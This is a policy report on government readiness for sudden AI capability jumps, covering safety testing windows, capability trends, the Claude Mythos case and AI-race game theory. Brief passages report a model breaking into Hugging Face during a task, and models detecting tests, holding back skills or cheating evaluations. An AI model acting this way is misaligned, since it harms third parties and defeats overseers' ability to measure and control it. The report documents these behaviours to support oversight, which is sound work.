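# Preparing governments for sudden advances in AI when competition puts safety testing at risk

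## Why government readiness depends on developers' safety tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Developers, the companies that train these models, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The frontier moves within months, so testers choose models by comparing them with the best existing ones. In its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art.

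Governments take an interest because a few of these models' capabilities affect public safety. Developers' own policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models. The US government often funded or took part in developing earlier technologies, so it had some idea of what was coming. But with frontier AI, researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, point out that private companies hold the critical information about capabilities. A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to ask the developer, or get the developer's agreement to test it.

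### From training to release

To train a model, a developer adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers. The model first learns from huge collections of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access to it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

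Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and they take place at all of these stages. Some test for dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, describes procedures for testing whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for instance by making a chemical weapon easier to develop. Others test behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Capability tests work best with the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Of the twelve developers whose policies METR compared, nine addressed when or how often they test, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities to avoid underestimating them.

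The testing window is the time testers have with a near-final model before the developer releases it or uses it internally. The US government sought such a window in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The original proposal was 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness and then shortened the period, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

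Those 30 days count back from the first release to outsiders, and by then a model may have been in use inside the company for some time. Harm can occur before release if insiders misuse the model, someone steals it, or the model itself acts harmfully, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. British testers at the AI Security Institute likewise wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development.

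### Who tests, and on what footing

Developers still do much of the safety testing in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Their staff see a model first and can test it at any stage, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it.

Private external evaluators get access through agreements with developers. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each may see. Apollo, for example, gets selected models (some unreleased), training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged. This access is deep, but the four will mostly study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model that did not. Officials should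 not assume that this work will also give early warning of a dangerous capability.

The US government's main AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. Since the autumn it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for evaluations before and after release, often on models with reduced safeguards, and in classified settings where necessary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Participation is voluntary, and at the time CAISI had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to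 let US government test AI models* noted.

The June order added a second route, in which the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the 30-day scheme covers. Under the order, the scheme cannot be read as a compulsory licence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

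AISI, a directorate of a British ministry, is in a weaker position still, because the developers it depends on are mostly foreign. It has no legal power to compel access. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had done their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI regained access after 17 days, more than half of a 30-day window. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed in October that testing of the latest models was under way. He added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian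 Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A developer's response to a bad test result depends largely on its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, centers on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific measure once a model reaches a specific capability. If a model reaches the level labeled High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level while still in development, OpenAI promises to apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

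The second of these promises became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring, stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks before, so it is hard to tell how much of this response was due to the written commitment. Such commitments are also easy to change. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) called them often relatively vague and openly preliminary, and defended this as the quickest way to learn. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include provisions for revising them. Officials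 can use a framework as a guide to what a developer intends, but should check which version is in force.

### What a shortened test costs a government

A capability jump is an advance in what AI models can do that comes clearly sooner than the previous trend implied. A likely recent example occurred on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built as its hardest hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months preparing the test and admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard. The network had no human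 defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result does not mean that they could break into any well-defended organisation.

Warning time is the time between the first evidence of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. One measure of it is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match closed models. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a closed model shows a new hacking capability on the day of its release, a government might have about half a year before something similar is free to download. Testing before release adds to that time and provides the only warning a government gets before the closed model goes on sale.

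A developer that shortens testing, perhaps because a rival is about to release a model, runs a greater risk of selling a dangerous product. It also leaves the government fewer days to prepare, and the government may not know it had those days. The table compares three testing windows for one imaginary model, using invented numbers. Day 0 is the day testing of the near-final model begins, and release means wide availability.

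| | 40-day window | 14-day window | 7-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence of the capability | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 25, from an outside researcher |
| Developer tells the government | Day 12 | Day 12 | Never |
| Release | Day 40 | Day 14 | Day 7 |
| Warning time | 30 days | 4 days | None |
| Days left for the government to act before release | 28 | 2 | 0 |

The government's time to prepare runs from the day the developer reports the first evidence of a capability to the day it releases the model. Shortening the testing window brings the release forward, but finding and reporting the evidence takes just as long, so the government loses every day that is cut. Cutting the window from 40 days to 14 shortens it by 65 per cent but reduces the government's time by 93 per cent. With a 7-day window, the test that would have found the capability never finishes, and the public has the model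 for 18 days before anyone knows what it can do.

Real cases will be more complicated. Tests during training can produce the first evidence before day 0, in which case a short final window matters less. A worrying result may also lead the developer to postpone the release, which is the purpose of an if-then commitment. A long window helps little if nobody runs the right test during it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the US scheme of review before release gives agencies time to probe a model, but leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to identify the risks. The delay d is a separate problem that reporting laws can address.

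### Three situations to prepare for

A developer may announce a sudden advance before releasing the model. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding software flaws and gave it to a group of American companies instead. The government then has some time and a developer willing to talk. It needs a plan that sets out whose systems to repair first, who should get early access, and which officials have the authority to decide.

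A jump in capability discovered after release is harder to deal with, because users already have the capability and some of them may have noticed it first. This can happen even with careful testers, because a test as demanding as Zero Energy takes months to build and a model can go on sale before the test is finished. The government then needs people who can quickly confirm or dismiss a claimed jump, a way to have the developer restrict access, and a way to warn the operators of exposed systems. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies, so the only options left are to warn operators and repair the exposed systems.

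In the last situation, a sudden advance happens inside a company and outsiders do not see it. Outsiders know about the August finding on Astra because OpenAI published it. If it had not, a model with possibly critical hacking capabilities would have existed without the public knowing, and it could have been stolen or caused accidents. Emergency plans for the day of release are of little use against this. Governments can prepare by arranging in advance for access to models in internal use, regular contact with the people who test them, and safe ways for employees to report concerns. Two governments can also be in different positions with the same model. Selected US organisations had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 while AISI did not.

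Officials first need to tell a capability jump from the ordinary trend, since a government that treats every new model as an emergency will soon stop being believed. They then need to understand when competition lowers safety and when it does not. There is some evidence on this from aircraft, vaccines, self-driving cars and nuclear power. Next, they need to check whether AI developers are cutting safety work and, whatever the answer, get warning from them in time. Developers will keep giving warning only if they don't lose business by being careful, so officials also need to make safety testing a cost that all developers share. Finally, the government has to decide what it must be able to do in a crisis, and then act in the first days after a jump.

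## Telling a capability jump from the ordinary trend

Officials can recognise a capability jump only if someone has already charted the ordinary trend. Evaluators mostly chart it by combining many tests into one index or by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### How evaluators build a trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A single benchmark is a poor guide to the trend, because scores stop rising once models solve nearly all its tasks. An index combines the results of many benchmarks. It uses a statistical procedure to estimate the ability score for each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best fit the known results. Models do not all need to take the same tests, so evaluators can add harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a general index of this kind, and its *Are Mythos’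 cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds a version for hacking that draws on about fifteen benchmarks.

A higher index score means a stronger model, but the number has no everyday meaning. A time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

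p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert a time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

AISI applies the same approach to hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate holds only for tasks like those in AISI's set, and for a model limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes).

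A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed another third. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

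### Reading off "months ahead"

Index scores have recently risen in roughly a straight line when plotted against release dates, while time horizons have doubled at roughly regular intervals. An analyst can measure how far ahead of the trend a model is by finding the date at which the line would have reached the model's score and counting the months from the model's release to that date. If time horizons double every D months, a model is D × log₂(measured horizon ÷ predicted horizon) months ahead. For example, if the doubling time is 4.7 months and the predicted horizon is 60 minutes, a new model with a horizon of 170 minutes is about 7 months ahead.

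Whether a new model counts as a jump depends on the trend line it is compared with. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability and found strong evidence in three that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two separate lines fitted better, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. An official using the single line would find nearly every recent model ahead of trend.

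There is also no agreed threshold, in months, for calling an advance "clearly" early. A government could set its own, perhaps the time it needs to warn the operators of exposed systems, and then check whether the low end of the estimate exceeds it.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

The best-documented candidate for a capability jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack.

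The evidence that Mythos jumped ahead of the trend is strong for exploit development. Epoch AI put it about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin cites a direct comparison on one version of Firefox, in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos produced 181.

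Flaw-finding is harder to judge because Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that was still difficult enough. It instead counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 prominent organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI scanners had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false positives and judging which flaws were serious.

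AISI tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack by simulating the takeover of a company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed the test before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

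AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. That checkpoint finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10.

The two checkpoints explain part of the dispute over whether Mythos was a jump. Sceptics said that GPT-5.5 matched it on many benchmarks and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Wiblin had told viewers in April that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth. He withdrew that claim and was evenly split on whether people had overstated the model's abilities. He also argued that the size of the jump matters little, since the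 right response depends on what models can do and where the trend is heading. If GPT-5.5 is just as good, the situation is worse, because the capability is spreading faster.

Wiblin's argument is sound for deciding which systems to repair, but officials still need to know the size of the jump to estimate how much notice they can expect next time. Mythos Preview was a capability jump in exploit development, probably of several months. Nobody has shown that it was also a jump in flaw-finding.

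### What delay costs

Even without a jump, AI capabilities can grow substantially in the time it takes to make a rule. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over T months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for hacking tasks. At that rate, an 18-month rule-making process would span 3.8 doublings, and models could complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long at the end as at the start.

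Other estimates differ. METR (2026) found a doubling time for software tasks of 196.5 days over its whole record, but 130.8 days since 2023. Lyptus Research found a doubling time for hacking of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
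|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.3 | 4.8-fold |
| METR, software, whole record | 6.5 months | 2.8 | 6.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 3.2 | 8.9-fold |
| AISI, hacking, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.8 | 14-fold |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 4.2 | 18-fold |

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A department that began drafting an 18-month plan in November would have had to triple the growth it expected, from about 5-fold to 14-fold, before it finished its first consultation. The February estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and AISI could not say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a still faster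 trend. A jump equal to 7 months of progress during the 18 months would bring the total to 25 months' worth, or 40-fold growth.

More recent measurements have not settled the question. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its software suite, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

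A 14-fold increase in task length means that a rule based on a fixed level of capability may describe old models by the time it takes effect, though the increase does not imply 14 times the danger.

### Why jumps happen, or seem to

Steady growth in a model's skill can produce a real jump in what it can accomplish. An attack with many steps fails if any step fails. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of success at each of 32 steps. At 90% per step it completes 3% of its attempts, at 95% it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. AISI's results partly fit this pattern. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, while complete runs went from none to three in ten.

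Other jumps come from the way testers score models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and appeared in larger ones. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets no credit for a sum unless every digit is right, its score stays near zero and then shoots up. With partial credit, the score for the same answers rises smoothly. Officials should ask for both kinds of score. Partial credit gives earlier notice that a capability is coming, but the all-or-nothing score is a better measure of potential harm because an attacker needs the whole attack to work.

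Running the same model with more computing power can produce a jump in capability. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its time-horizon tests to compare them over time. In its network simulations it allows 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. Anyone who can pay for more computing may therefore get results that the time-horizon tests did not predict. More computing power during training, or a new training method, can also produce a stronger model sooner.

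### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that speeds up its own development would matter more for future trends than any other cause. Better models do more of the research, which produces better models sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that could slow this loop: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks resist automation, and training runs take months. Whether the loop overcomes the first depends on the return to research effort. Once research is fully automated, progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but these rest on limited data. They also consider the evidence on computing power mixed.

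Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, includes a test for this. One way to meet the policy's threshold for automated research is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

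Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold, for a combined gain of 9-fold. At twice that rate, two such years of progress happen in one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Doubling the rate of AI progress also takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough guess for the speed-up needed today is 10 times.

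The test proved hard to apply because the result was close to the threshold and the measurements were imprecise. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report stated this with less certainty, and that METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With Anthropic's 9-fold baseline, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year and a factor of 2 means an 81-fold gain, which no current measurement can tell apart.

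METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On the same baseline, that interval corresponds to a gain of between 27-fold and about 470-fold. The starting point is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR noted growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

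It is harder still to show that AI caused the speed-up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. However, Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated such informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

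On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. It also explains that Anthropic allowed itself to rely on expectations because, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already done. Anthropic has admitted to investors that in the past it failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind.

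Sceptics doubt that gains on benchmarks carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks than the charts imply. He also says OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. METR's November tests give the sceptics some support, because models asked to design new evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The acceleration is well supported for tasks with clear right answers, such as coding. Hacking tasks often have clear right answers too, so doubts about AI's judgment should not reassure officials much about cyberattacks.

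### Which way the errors run

Saturated benchmarks, on which models already score near the maximum, make progress look too small. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time, so a model twice as good would have scored the same. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used before November. Its estimate for an early version of Mythos was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A harder test can then make progress look too large, because several months of hidden progress show up on one day.

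Models that recognise a test also usually make the risk look too small, because they may behave better than they would in ordinary use or hold back a skill. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Cheating makes the risk look too large, since a model that finds a shortcut gets a score that overstates its skill. METR has people check suspicious runs for this reason.

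The public trend line lags behind the real frontier because it leaves out unreleased models. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw results from three internal Anthropic models, all stronger than any public model. Data from new unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. When a developer releases such a model, the public may see a jump where the developer saw steady progress. Public measurements also have gaps. For example, METR's chart still had no result for GPT-5.5 after its May update. If officials see no jump in the public data, that is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

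An advance can look larger than it is when testers use an undefended network, rely on a handful of lucky runs, or give the new model a large budget that older models did not have. Before raising an alarm, officials should find out which checkpoint was tested, how many attempts and tokens it had, and whether a second kind of measurement gives a similar result. They should also ask for an older model to be run with the same budget. Epoch AI lacked that comparison, so it could not tell how much of the surge in discovered flaws was due to Mythos and how much to the money spent looking for them.

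## When competition lowers safety and when it does not

Competition usually gives customers better products, and customers often want safety. But in a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do or might. Researchers have modelled how such a race can start among AI developers that would all rather be careful. Economists and political scientists have measured what happened when competition, deadlines or poor profits put pressure on garages, credit-rating agencies, a drug regulator, airlines and nuclear plants.

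### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

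A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

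The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. It depends on what the teams know about one another. Suppose every capability is public and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only with a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking if

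s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can set its safety level no higher than Δ/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The runner-up then has nothing to gain by overtaking. It would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which would make overtaking worth just under 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Doubling the lead instead of halving the enmity would raise safety just as much. The runner-up never wins in this model, but the leader still cuts its precautions to stay ahead, so a developer can come under pressure from a rival that is behind.

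### More teams and more information

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it also loses ε/n, because a disaster becomes more likely in the cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose full safety. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, unless µ/(en) was above 1 before the doubling.

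If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when µ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
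|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. For example, when the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (µ) is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

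Teams are safest throughout when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised the model's creators. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on the model's parameters. In the table, the two are equally safe at enmity 1, and public information is safer at enmity 0.5.

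This result concerns only what rivals learn, so it does not rule out telling governments about a new capability. A confidential report warns a government without showing competitors how close the race is. A public ranking of unreleased models could make a close race more dangerous.

The model's percentages are not forecasts. Its race has a single finish line, whereas real developers release one AI system after another. Every precaution in the model also slows a team down, although some safety work improves the product. The model is still useful for showing that a small lead, strong enmity between teams and (usually) a large number of rivals each lower safety, even when every team understands the danger.

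### What later models changed

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and their co-authors have since changed several of these assumptions. If luck helps decide the race, along with skill and speed, knowing more about rivals does not always raise the danger. They also considered advances in safety research. A developer that needs fewer resources to make a model safe may use the rest to go faster. Better safety techniques then reduce the risk by less than expected, and in some cases increase it.

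Models also make different assumptions about who a disaster harms. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds, in which careful developers spend resources on precautions and careless ones skip them and move faster. Only the careless developer bears the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts everyone, so a team that cuts precautions imposes most of the damage on others. A company that risks only its own product has much more reason to be careful than one that risks other people's networks.

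Newer work also examines whether developers could agree to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two such models. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They may race forever if the risk is low, but will not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

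Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh study firms that move repeatedly and can respond to each other, while Armstrong's teams choose once. A firm that might hold back if its rival does needs to be able to see that the rival is holding back. Developers today are closer to the repeated case, so secrecy is probably less useful to them than Armstrong's 2013 model implies.

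*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which fits the prediction that weaker teams take more risk. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done, and their attitude to risk did not explain their choices on its own. But they faced no public, board or regulator, so the experiment is better evidence of who will reduce safety first than of how much they will reduce it.

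### When rivals can afford to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation on safety easier: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. A simple game shows what each one means. Two developers each decide whether to test a model fully or cut the tests short. One of them believes that the other will test fully with probability p. Its payoff is A if both test fully, B if only it does, C if only its rival does and D if neither does. It does better by testing fully if

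pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D.

High trust means p is large. Shared upside means A is high, so both developers do well when both are careful. Low exposure means B is not too bad, so a careful developer can survive a careless rival. Low advantage means C is small, because a developer gains little from exploiting the other's care. Shared downside means D is low, so both lose badly if both are careless.

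For example, suppose A is 3, B is 0, C is 2.5 and D is 1. The developer should test fully only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If B rises to 0.5, perhaps because some customers stay with the careful company, it only needs to be more than half sure. But if C is greater than A and D is greater than B, the developer does better by cutting tests whatever its rival does, so trust will not change its decision. Officials who bring developers together to build trust should therefore first check whether a developer would still gain by cutting tests when its rival does not.

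Askell and colleagues also think that some rival developers misjudge their situation. Developers may focus too much on who is ahead and too little on what both could gain or lose, or they may overestimate how much their interests conflict. Correcting these mistakes takes little effort, but it does not resolve real conflicts. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does, limits that developer's exposure but spreads the rival's lapse to a second company.

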